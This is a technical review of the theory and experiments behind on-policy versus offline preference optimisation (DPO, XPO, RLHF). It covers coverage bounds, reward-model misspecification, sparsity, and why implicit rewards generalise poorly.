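Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed in their bounds, but in online training it changes every round because each new batch of responses comes from an updated policy. Kim and colleagues argue that this change makes on-policy training with fresh labels so effective. If an update brings the policy closer to the best one, the next pairs of responses are more like the best policy's, so their labels are more informative and the next update is more accurate. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. The process needs a large enough first batch to start, but it doesn't need deliberate exploration.

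### Coverage as variation in features

Their main analysis uses *linear softmax* policies, which have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big).$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ features of the response, scaled to have length at most 1, and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. They also assume *realisability*, which means that some $\theta^*$ of size at most $R$ gives exactly the optimal policy $\pi^*$.

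A comparison can only reveal the weight of a feature if the two responses differ in it. Coverage therefore depends on how much the features of a policy's responses vary. Write $\bar\phi_\pi(x)$ for the average features of the policy's responses to $x$, and define the covariance

$$\mathbb{V}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[(\phi(x,y)-\bar\phi_\pi(x))(\phi(x,y)-\bar\phi_\pi(x))^\top\big].$$

The coverage of $\pi^*$ by $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which $u^\top\mathbb{V}(\pi^*)u\le C\,u^\top\mathbb{V}(\pi)u$ for every combination of features $u$.

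Suppose the only feature is whether a response contains a joke. The best policy includes a joke in half its responses, so the feature's variance is 0.25. If the reference policy includes one in 1% of its responses, the variance is 0.0099, $C$ is about 25, and only 2 pairs in 100 compare a response that has a joke with one that doesn't. If the first update raises the rate to 20%, $C$ falls to about 1.6 and 32 pairs in 100 make that useful comparison.

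This $C$ never exceeds the largest probability ratio between the two policies and can be far smaller. For the reference policy in this example, that ratio is 50. Let $C_p(\rho)$ be the worst coverage among policies whose weights lie within $\rho$ of $\theta^*$ in the $p$-norm, with $p$ between 1 and 2. $C_p(0)$ is 1, and $C_p(\rho)$ is at most $e^{2\rho}$.

### The limit for comparisons from the initial policy

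Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for any learner that has only $n$ labelled pairs from the reference policy. It is a *minimax* bound, which gives the error of the best possible learner on the hardest problem in a class. For $p=1$ and large $n$,

$$\inf_{\hat\theta}\sup_{\theta^*}\mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_1\big]\gtrsim d\sqrt{\frac{C_1(R)}{n}},$$

where $\gtrsim$ means "at least a constant times". The KL divergence from the optimal policy to the learned one is at least of order $C_1(R)/n$. For $p>1$ the parameter error is at least of order $\sqrt{d\,C_p(R)/n}$.

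The proof for $p=1$ uses a badly skewed reference policy. For example, suppose it gives one response 99% of the time and ten others 0.1% each, while the optimal policy gives all eleven about equally often. With $\beta=1/8$, this happens if people prefer each rare response to the common one about 70% of the time. Among 1,000 pairs from the reference policy, about 980 compare the common response with itself and so provide no information, and each rare response appears in about two pairs. The proof constructs many possible optimal policies that differ only in small changes to the rewards of the rare responses, and shows that the labels are not enough to distinguish them until $n$ is very large. Collecting more pairs helps only slowly because about 98% of them are still uninformative.

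The bound applies to pairs sampled from this reference policy, not to fixed datasets in general. If the pairs came from another model, that model's coverage would replace $C_1(R)$, so a fixed dataset sampled from a policy close to $\pi^*$ would not have this disadvantage.

### What on-policy DPO gains

The theorem for on-policy DPO concerns Kim and colleagues' idealised procedure with an exact oracle, run for $K$ rounds of $n$ pairs. Each round fits DPO to the new batch alone. The penalty always refers to the original reference policy. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest variance of the optimal policy's responses along any direction in feature space, let $\eta$ be a chosen rate of shrinkage between 0 and 1, and define

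$$\xi_n=\frac{52\,e^{4\beta R}d^{2/p}}{\lambda\eta^2n}\ln\frac{9\beta RKn}{\delta}.$$

The theorem has a batch-size threshold, which is that $\xi_n$ must be below a constant multiple of $1/C_p(R)$. It also needs mild conditions on the size and growth of $C_p$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_K\,\|\,\pi^*)\le\|\hat\theta_K-\theta^*\|_p^2\le\max\left(\frac{e^2}{\beta^2}\,\xi_n,\;R^2\eta^{2K}\right).$$

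The term $R^2\eta^{2K}$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The other term is the error left by random labels. Even with perfect coverage, a hundred comparisons with a true preference of 80% may split 75 to 25. A larger $n$ reduces this error, but further rounds don't remove it, since each round fits only its own batch.

The proof tracks the distance $\rho_k$ between the current weights and $\theta^*$. Fitting DPO gives a reward that is accurate on the current policy's responses, and coverage extends this accuracy to the optimal policy's responses. This gives the recursion $\rho_{k+1}^2=a_nC_p(\rho_k)$, where $a_n$ is roughly proportional to $1/n$. For example, with $R=10$, $C_1(\rho)=e^\rho$ (roughly how coverage grows in the lower-bound construction) and $a_n=0.0001$, the distance falls from 10 to 1.48, then to 0.021, and then stays at about 0.01. The coverage constant falls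 from about 22,000 to 4.4 and then to almost 1, after which better coverage cannot reduce the distance further.

Kim and colleagues convert the two theorems into counts of labelled pairs for $\beta$ of order $1/R$. To bring the error below $\Delta$, an offline learner needs at least on the order of $C_p(R)/\Delta^2$ pairs. On-policy DPO needs about $\ln(R/\Delta)$ rounds, each with a batch of about $\max(R^2/\Delta^2,\,C_p(R))$, up to logarithmic factors. The table below uses $R=10$ and $C_1(R)=e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ and sets all hidden constants to 1.

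| Target error $\Delta$ | Offline pairs, at least | On-policy batch | Rounds | On-policy total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 22,000 | 5 | 110,000 |
| 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million | 7 | 7 million |

The on-policy learner needs 20 times fewer labels for the looser target and about 31 times fewer for the stricter one. Poor coverage multiplies the number of labels that offline training needs for a given precision, whereas in on-policy training it sets a minimum batch size. The number of labels needed on-policy still grows as $1/\Delta^2$. The paper's introduction omits the term for label randomness, so it gives the on-policy total as $\ln(1/\Delta)\,C_p(R)$, which would be about 100,000 pairs for the stricter target. Kim and colleagues' phrase "exponential separation" is right for the labels needed because of coverage, but not for the total.

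The figures do not predict how many labels a real project needs. With ten features, $\lambda=0.1$ and $p=1$, the constants in $\xi_n$ multiply to about 2.8 million before including the logarithm and the factor $1/\eta^2$. The comparison is also between an upper bound for one method and the worst case for the other.

The recursion suggests a practical schedule for batch sizes. Early batches must be large because coverage is poor, and the last must be large because high precision requires a lot of data, but those in between can be smaller. If $C_p$ grows fast enough, the total is about one large initial batch plus one large final batch.

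### Responses the first batch misses

The threshold requires the first batch to contain enough of the useful responses, which can be very hard to satisfy. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) study a problem with two responses in which the reference policy almost never gives the better one. They prove that online DPO, which adds one labelled pair per round, can remain at least $1/8$ short of the best value of the objective for $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at $\beta=0.01$. Until the better response is sampled, the labelled pairs provide no signal that favours it. Kim and colleagues accept this limit, and their theorem describes how training speeds up once the useful responses begin to appear.

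The remedy in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* is an algorithm called XPO. Each round pairs a response from the current policy with one, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference policy, and the next policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where the DPO loss sums over all pairs collected so far. The added term rewards the policy for making the reference policy's usual responses less likely. XPO therefore encourages the kind of shift towards unjudged responses that HyPO's penalty discourages. The difference is that XPO obtains labels for the unfamiliar responses, so a bad guess is corrected by later comparisons.

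Xie and colleagues prove that XPO's shortfall after $T$ labels is of order $\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}\ln|\Pi|/T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the range of the rewards. $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. $C_{\text{cov}}$, the *coverability*, is the largest probability ratio when the best possible sampling distribution replaces the reference policy. In the two-response problem, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2 because one can sample each response half the time, however rarely the reference policy gives the better one. The guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that training finds the minimum of a generally non-convex objective. The paper includes no experiments.

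Xiong, Dong and colleagues had already brought exploration into the theory of preference learning in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They treated RLHF with a KL penalty as a problem of choosing among responses to a prompt, and analysed it with offline data, online data and both. Their offline method is pessimistic, meaning that it discounts responses whose reward is uncertain given the data. Their online method uses one policy to exploit what has been learned from the comparisons and a second to explore around it. According to Kim and colleagues, the online guarantee requires batches of order $d/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is now the shortfall in the objective, and doesn't depend on the initial coverage. But it requires at least on the order of $d$ rounds, and the exploring policy has to be recomputed after each one.

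A developer who already owns a large offline dataset would rather not collect new labels for what it already covers. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) add a sample of old comparisons to each round of an XPO-style algorithm. The old data reduces uncertainty where it has coverage, so online labels are needed mainly elsewhere. They prove that the combination needs fewer samples than purely offline or purely online learning. For a class of problems with linear structure, their bound on the number of samples is below the lower bounds for both. The result doesn't depend on the quality of the old data, so even a dataset from which no offline method could learn a good policy can reduce the number of online labels needed. Bose and colleagues point out that the earlier hybrid analysis by Xiong and colleagues assumed coverage of the optimal policy and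 didn't quantify the saving.

### Choosing pairs instead of only sampling them

Kim and colleagues show that a well-designed sampler can also remove the dependence on initial coverage. In each round, it draws half the data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, $\pi^g$, called a preferential G-optimal design. For each prompt, they choose the mix of responses that minimises the largest uncertainty about any response's reward relative to the average, and then choose how often to use each prompt. The resulting comparisons vary along every feature that matters.

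Two rounds are enough because the designed pairs in the first round give the updated policy good coverage, so pairs sampled from it in the second round give an accurate estimate. The batch size is of order $dR^2/\Delta^2$, with the error measured over the optimal policy's responses, and neither $C_p(R)$ nor $\lambda$ appears in it. The design needs no information from training, so its half of the data can be planned in advance. But it requires a calculation over all possible responses for every prompt, which is infeasible for ordinary text, and the language-model experiments omit it.

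Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study how quickly gradient descent corrects the implicit reward when each response has its own adjustable score and the gradients are exact, with no error from finite data. For a nearly correct policy, the correction from a pair is proportional to the slope of the logistic function at the true reward difference. That slope is 0.25 for equally good responses and about 0.20 when the difference is 1, so pairs with unequal rewards are corrected more slowly. Their sampler compensates by choosing those pairs more often, using either the true rewards or, in a version that developers could implement, the policy's implicit rewards.

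After $T$ steps, the error in any reward difference is at most $0.588^T$ with uniform sampling and at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$ with the implicit-reward sampler. After five steps, these bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002. When gradients are noisy, the guarantee is only that the error falls to within 14 times the noise scale. The gap between the two bounds also does not explain why on-policy sampling beats sampling from the reference policy, because Shi and colleagues map both onto the slower uniform case. They explain that advantage separately, noting that reward errors matter most on responses that the optimal or current policy is likely to give.

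### Learning from scores instead of winners

If the labeller can supply scores, the learner need not reduce each pair to a random winner. *Reward distillation* trains the policy so that the difference in implicit reward between two responses matches the difference in their scores. Kim and colleagues prove that sampling the pairs on-policy gives an error of at most about

$$\max\left(\frac{R\,D_{\mathcal F}}{\eta n},\;R\eta^K,\;\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\right),$$

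ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $D_{\mathcal F}$ measures the complexity of the class of reward functions, and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's own error on the optimal policy's responses. With ten times as many pairs, the sampling term is ten times smaller. For DPO on random labels it would be only about three times smaller. This result goes beyond linear policies, but it needs its own coverage condition, based on average absolute deviations, and a policy class that can represent the reward model's scores.

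The choice of penalty matters when training runs for several rounds. REBEL, a distillation method, penalises departure from the previous round's policy. If one round turns even odds into 4 to 1, repeating the update makes them 16 to 1 and then 64 to 1, although the reward difference hasn't changed. Eventually the policy gives only its highest-scoring response. Kim and colleagues propose keeping the original reference policy in the penalty, or subtracting from the next round's target the reward that the policy has already learned. Xiong and colleagues also kept the original reference policy in their iterative DPO.

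### The experiments

Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and used a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model to label preferences. In on-policy DPO, the model generated new pairs in each of five rounds. The offline version trained for five passes over the pairs from the first round. Over five runs, on-policy training improved the win rate significantly, while the offline version levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

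They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 32.0%. The offline runs took three passes over the data for DPO and preference distillation, and five for REBEL.

| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
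| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with adjusted rewards | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

Preference distillation, which calculates soft labels from the scores, didn't overtake ordinary DPO on this measure, so the faster rate in the theory is not visible here. REBEL's decline after round three fits the prediction, but the decline is less than one percentage point, and the chat results don't include a measure of variation between runs.

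A larger problem is that the on-policy runs received new labelled pairs in every round, while the offline runs reused one batch. In the summarisation experiment, the on-policy learner trained on five times as many distinct pairs. Either better coverage or more labels could explain its advantage.

Shi and colleagues' experiments come closer to separating the two. Each method generated pairs in three rounds for a fixed set of prompts and labelled them with the same reward model. On a safety dataset, pairs from the reference policy led to a final win rate of 73.3%, on-policy pairs to 78.3% and their own sampler to 80.7%. On general prompts, the figures were 79.0%, 83.5% and 84.4%. The gain from on-policy pairs is hard to attribute to the number of labels. The evidence for their own sampler is weaker on the general prompts, where its lead is smaller than the variation between runs. The same reward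 model also decided the win rates, so they measure how well each method learned that model's preferences, not whether people would prefer the answers.

### Where the theorem stops

Training changes a real language model's features, so the model is not linear in a fixed set of them. Kim and colleagues say their argument extends to more general policies if coverage is suitably defined, and that a policy class that only approximates the optimum adds an error that doesn't vanish. The size of that error matters because online DPO can also fail when the policy class is misspecified.

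The requirement that the optimal policy's responses vary in every direction is hard to meet when that policy strongly favours one response. In the earlier example where people prefer A with probability 80%, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ favours A by about a million to one. Its variance is then about one in a million, so $1/\lambda$ multiplies the required batch size by about a million. Near the optimum, almost every on-policy pair would contain the same response twice. Xie and colleagues also warn that when $\beta$ is small, drawing both responses from the current policy can stop a learner exploring, even if the reference policy has good coverage. XPO therefore draws one of them from elsewhere.

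The assumption about labels matters most for the puzzle of shared data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if the labels come from a source other than the exact oracle, the policy converges to that source's preferences. A reward model fitted to the offline dataset is one such source, and its mistakes on rare responses remain when the policy gives those responses more often.

The lower bound covers every estimator that uses only the $n$ original comparisons, including one that fits a reward model to them, samples from the policy and labels the samples with the reward model. In the example with ten rare responses, each of those responses would appear in about two of the reward model's 1,000 training pairs. Labelling more samples with that model wouldn't make up for the shortage, but a few hundred fresh judgements would help.

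## The case for a separately trained reward model

A reward model fitted to the offline dataset can't add information about people's preferences, yet policies trained on its labels do better than policies trained directly on the same data. One explanation is that a given set of comparisons is enough to train a model to evaluate responses well, but not to generate them well. DPO uses one network for both tasks because it derives the reward from the policy, which would be the weak point of offline training if this explanation is right.

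### When a reward model changes nothing

Swamy and colleagues first give conditions under which training a separate reward model has no benefit. Their proof is short when there is no reference policy, $\beta$ is 1, and an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. The implicit reward of a response is then its log-probability, $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

When the policies and the explicit reward models can express the same reward functions, both fits arrive at the same one, $\hat r(x,y)=\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$. The reinforcement learning stage then looks for the policy with the smallest KL divergence from

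$$\frac{\exp(\hat r(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\hat r(x,y'))}=\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\hat\pi(y'\mid x)}=\hat\pi(y\mid x).$$

The answer is $\hat\pi$, the policy that direct training had already found.

For simplicity, the proof assumes that only one function fits best. If several fit equally well, the two procedures have the same set of solutions, but the theorem doesn't determine which one each procedure reaches. This matters because a preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, so many functions can agree on the data and differ elsewhere.

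### Testing the rival explanations

To find out why practice departs from the theorem, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the summaries of 600 posts, and the researchers repeated each experiment with three random seeds. Their "online" training used a single batch of responses, all generated by the starting policy.

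Online runs had win rates 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline runs that started from the same fine-tuned model, and the gap stayed about the same when both used smaller fractions of the data. An online round also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, again without new human labels. A quirk of the judge is unlikely to explain this improvement, because the policy also scored better on the likelihood objective that both methods are supposed to optimise.

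Song and colleagues attribute the gap between offline and online training to offline training's failure to keep the policy near the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap. Adding a KL penalty to DPO didn't close it, an offline method with no reference policy (SimPO) does well on several benchmarks, and online training also does better on tasks where staying close to the reference policy helps little. They add that their online and offline runs used the same regulariser, but this argument is weaker than the others. The online runs applied the regulariser to responses from the policy at the start of training, whereas Song and colleagues object that DPO applies it only to responses in the offline dataset.

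Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that it is unclear why these samples would help when a model trained on the old data labels them. The benefit might be computational. Redundant samples might make a good policy easier to find, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even if the original squares already determine the answer. Swamy and colleagues tested this by generating and labelling responses to extra prompts, which nearly tripled the online training set but barely changed the win rate. More samples no longer helped much, but the first batch could still have helped for computational reasons.

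Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data, such as the human comparisons, which came from many policies. To test this, they built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote both responses and GPT-4o chose the winner. An online round still improved the offline DPO policy, but online training from the fine-tuned model now only matched offline training. They find this unsurprising, because the reward model was relabelling the same kind of responses that GPT-4o had already labelled. The result still counts somewhat against the view that a reward model is enough by itself to give online training its advantage.

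The remaining rival explanation is that explicit reward models are more accurate on unfamiliar responses. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that DPO's implicit reward ranked responses less accurately than a standard reward model when the test data differed from the training data. Their comparison changed two things at once, because DPO's reward is both a sum over tokens and relative to a reference policy. Swamy and colleagues therefore added an intermediate model whose reward was a sum over tokens with no reference policy. On held-out comparisons from the original distribution, the explicit model was the most accurate, followed by the intermediate model and then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when each model had to pick the best of many new samples. Explicit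 models therefore have an advantage even on familiar kinds of responses, and that advantage still needs explaining.

### A simple judge and a complicated writer

Swamy and colleagues say a problem has a *generation-verification gap* when recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. In a maze, for example, you can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one you have to know which way to turn at every junction.

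Something similar happens when a language model writes token by token, because the right probability for a token depends on what could follow it. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each possible next token by $\exp(q^*/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one, where

$$q^*(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r^*(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

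Here $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to and including that token, and the expectation is over the reference policy's completions of it.

Suppose a summary earns a reward of 2 if it ends with the main point of the post and 0 otherwise, and $\beta=1$. The reference policy reaches the main point 90% of the time after opening A and 10% of the time after opening B. The values of $\exp(q^*)$ are $0.9e^2+0.1\approx6.75$ for A and $0.1e^2+0.9\approx1.64$ for B, so the optimal policy raises the odds of A over B by a factor of about 4.1. The reward doesn't depend on the opening, so a reward model only has to recognise the main point, while the policy must also learn which openings tend to lead to it. DPO's implicit reward comes from the policy's token probabilities, so fitting it also requires learning which openings tend to lead to the main point.

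Swamy and colleagues propose that this difference explains the online advantage if good rewards are simpler than the policies that are optimal for them, and if training needs fewer examples to learn simple functions, even in a large network. There is independent evidence that neural networks trained by gradient descent favour simple functions. If both conditions hold, the first stage of online training would find a simple reward and the second would consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline training has to search among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training would find the same policy as the two-stage method if it were restricted to this smaller set, provided the reinforcement learning stage is exact and the resulting policy's implicit reward is also simple. They know of no convenient way to impose the restriction except by fitting a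 reward model first.

Their evidence that judging summaries is comparatively easy comes from varying the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several samples almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

They then removed the supposed cause of the advantage in two experiments. The first used two-word summaries, which leave little to plan, and an online round improved the offline policy by about 1 percentage point at most. The second used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the same order in the new one. Judging by this measure requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. The online round brought no improvement, although the policy still had room to improve, since a second pass of offline DPO raised the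 score slightly.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations fit them too. For the two-word task, GPT-4o wrote and labelled the comparisons, so the source of the data changed along with the length. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model had to predict overlap with a text that wasn't in its input. If its labels were poor, online training would have failed regardless of whether judging was easier than writing. The experiment with smaller datasets was also a weak test. The hypothesis predicts that the gap disappears with unlimited data, but when the gap stayed constant, Swamy and colleagues concluded that even the full dataset was far too small. They also didn't measure the complexity of the rewards and policies directly. They describe the hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it.

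### When one of the models is too limited

The equivalence theorem requires the two model classes to match. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they don't. It assumes unlimited comparisons from the reference policy and perfect optimisation, and measures each policy by $J$, its true reward minus the KL penalty. A reward model class is *misspecified* if it doesn't contain the true reward $r^*$, and a policy class is misspecified if it doesn't contain the optimal policy $\pi^*$.

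We can put numbers on their examples with three responses. People like $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally, with a reward of 12 each, and $y_3$ has a reward of 0. The reference policy produces each response with probability $1/3$, and $\beta=1$. In a misspecified class, the score of $y_3$ must be halfway between the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$, and those two scores can differ by at most 4.

| Reward class | Policy class | General result | $J$, RLHF | $J$, DPO |
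|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Both find the optimal policy | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Correct | Misspecified | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Misspecified | Correct | DPO finds the optimal policy, RLHF may not | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Misspecified | Misspecified | Equal if the classes match, otherwise either can win | 8.0 | 8.0 |

When only the policy class is misspecified, DPO cannot fit all the comparisons. Comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_3$ raise the score of $y_1$, which pushes $y_2$ below $y_3$. Comparisons between $y_2$ and $y_3$ push equally hard in the opposite direction, so the two effects cancel and DPO returns the reference policy, which produces the worthless $y_3$ a third of the time. RLHF's policy doesn't need to fit the comparisons because the reward model already has. It can favor $y_1$ at the expense of the other good response, $y_2$, and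 produce $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ with probabilities of 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117.

The result reverses when the reward class is misspecified instead. The conflict now affects the reward model, which gives all three responses the same score, so the reinforcement learning stage has nothing to improve. DPO's unrestricted policy fits the comparisons exactly, so using a separate reward model gives a worse result. This situation is plausible in practice, since OpenAI's InstructGPT project trained a policy with 175 billion parameters using a reward model with 6 billion. Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, in which DPO beat PPO, may be another case. Shi and colleagues suggest that the reward model there was weak, since it started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three passes over the data.

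If the reward and policy classes are misspecified in different ways, fitting the comparisons better can lead to a worse policy. In one of the paper's examples, the true rewards of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are 1, 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The reward class contains a single function, which correctly ranks $y_1$ above $y_3$ but wrongly ranks $y_3$ above $y_2$. DPO can choose from a wider class and fits the comparisons better, but it again returns the reference policy, with $J$ of about 0.67. RLHF optimises the wrong reward but reaches 0.73, because that reward favours $y_1$, one of the two good responses.

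They tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using prompts from a safety dataset and an existing reward model as the source of true preferences. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the trained reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF performed better when the policy was weak, and DPO performed better when the reward model was weak. DPO also performed better when both were weak, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model. The DPO runs were online and used labels from the existing reward model, so the experiment doesn't test the case where both methods must learn from the same offline dataset.

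### Why fresh labels may not rescue a weak policy

Online DPO with fresh labels might be expected to overcome a weak policy class by collecting the comparisons that matter most. The most promising sampling rule for this purpose is PILAF, which Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues introduced in *PILAF* (2025) as a refinement of the implicit-reward sampler from Shi, Zhou and Du. It draws a pair of responses with probability proportional to

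$$\frac{\pi(y)\,\pi(y')}{\sigma'\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)},$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function and $\hat r$ is the implicit reward.

Dividing by the sigmoid's slope brings DPO close to the RLHF objective, $J$. Let $\Delta^*$ be the true reward difference for a pair and $\hat\Delta$ the implicit one. A gradient step that increases $J$ corrects each on-policy pair in proportion to $\Delta^*-\hat\Delta$. A DPO step corrects it in proportion to the error in the preference probability, $\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\hat\Delta)$, which is approximately $\sigma'(\hat\Delta)(\Delta^*-\hat\Delta)$ when the error is small. PILAF's sampling cancels the extra factor $\sigma'(\hat\Delta)$. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO with this sampler approximately maximises $J$, though the approximation error can be large if the rewards are large or the implicit reward fits them badly.

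A misspecified policy class can make a bad fit unavoidable. In the example above, RLHF found a policy whose implicit reward puts $y_1$ 4 points above $y_2$ and 2 points above $y_3$. The true difference between $y_1$ and $y_3$ is 12, so the implicit difference is 10 points too small. DPO with PILAF makes a correction of only about 1.1, because the preference probability is already close to its maximum. The implicit difference between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is 4 points too large, and the correction for it is about 27. This second correction dominates, so training pulls the policy back to the reference policy and the lower $J$ of 8.0. Better sampling and fresh labels don't help, because minimizing the DPO loss still means fitting the policy to preferences that it can't represent.

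Online DPO can outperform RLHF when the reward class has the same limits as the policy class. Suppose the rewards are 24, 12 and 0, and the restrictions are unchanged. Offline DPO and RLHF both give all pairs equal weight and reach a $J$ of about 15.6, while online DPO with ordinary on-policy sampling reaches 20.3. As the policy comes to favour $y_1$, it rarely samples pairs of $y_2$ and $y_3$, the comparisons that were moving it in the wrong direction. RLHF doesn't get this benefit because it fits its reward model only once, to responses from the reference policy. So these results don't support a general preference for explicit reward models over online DPO.

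Shi and colleagues also cite the narrow-dataset experiment by Swamy and colleagues as evidence that online DPO adds little when the policy class is misspecified. Swamy and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, since an online round still improved the offline DPO policy. The experiment also used labels from a learned reward model, whereas the theorem concerns labels from the true source.

### Learning a reward that depends on few features

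Even when neither class is misspecified, a reward model may need fewer comparisons than a policy. Shi and colleagues show this with two-token responses. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features, and the second token adds a simple bonus. The policy's probabilities for the first token must also reflect the expected bonus from the second, as in the formula for $q^*$. They design the features so that this expected bonus can depend on all $d$ of them. The policy may therefore have to estimate $d$ weights for the first token, compared with $k$ nonzero weights for the reward model.

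With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that uses only $k$ of $d$ features has an average squared error in reward differences on the data of at most order $k\log d/n$. For DPO, this error is at least of order $d/n$ in the worst case, whatever the fitting method. If $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and $n=10$ million, the bounds without constants are 0.0000069 for the reward model and 0.0001 for DPO, a difference of about 14 times. The example uses this many comparisons because the DPO bound applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2\log d$, or about 7 million.

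The reward model gets this advantage by searching for the best set of $k$ features, and there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 out of 1,000. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical method, which penalises large weights. Its guarantee is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or 0.0026 in the example, which is worse than the $d/n$ guarantee for DPO with ordinary maximum likelihood. A reward model fitted by ordinary maximum likelihood has the same guarantee as DPO, so the proven advantage requires both a separate model and a method that uses the sparsity.

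It also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues report that Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, obtained an effective reward model using 4.2% to 7.5% of the features. At 5%, the advantage in the example falls from 14 times to about 3 times. The bounds on $J$ are even less decisive. With constants dropped and $k=10$, they separate the two methods only between about 7 and 14 million comparisons.

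Their small experiment is more relevant to ordinary practice because it doesn't use a special method for sparse rewards. They trained GPT-2 Large both as an explicit reward model and with DPO, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of two responses. They did this separately for judgments of which response was safer and which was better. All the models fitted at least 85% of their training data. The explicit model learned the preferences better when data was scarce, as the theory predicts, though the experiment can't show that sparsity was the reason.

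### Rewards that follow the wording

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer a different reason why implicit rewards are less accurate. They argue that these rewards depend too much on the particular tokens in a response and too little on its meaning.

Before a language model predicts a token, it turns the text so far into a *hidden representation*, a long list of numbers that captures much of the meaning. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden representation $h$ of the whole response. Suppose training changes only the final layer. After a step on one comparison, the reward of another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes in proportion to

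$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, a measure of how well two lists of numbers align. The reward rises if the response resembles the winner more than the loser, even if it shares no words with either.

Training on a comparison changes the implicit reward of a new response by a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a response in the comparison. Each term includes a coefficient that depends on the two tokens. When the second token comes from the winner, the coefficient is positive if the tokens are identical and often negative if they differ, particularly if either could plausibly have replaced the other. Training can therefore lower the reward of a response that paraphrases the winner.

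The simplest case has one-word responses. Suppose the preference data ranks "Yes" above "No", and the model must then compare "Sure" with "Never", which don't appear in that data. DPO doesn't change the scores of these two unseen words, so their implicit rewards stay equal however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting an implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on unseen words. An explicit reward model can rank "Sure" and "Never" correctly if their hidden representations differ in roughly the same way as those of "Yes" and "No".

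With longer responses, implicit reward models can do worse than chance. In one experiment, four small language models were trained as explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Four ways of agreeing were the preferred responses, and four ways of disagreeing were the rejected ones. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%, ranking almost every pair backwards.

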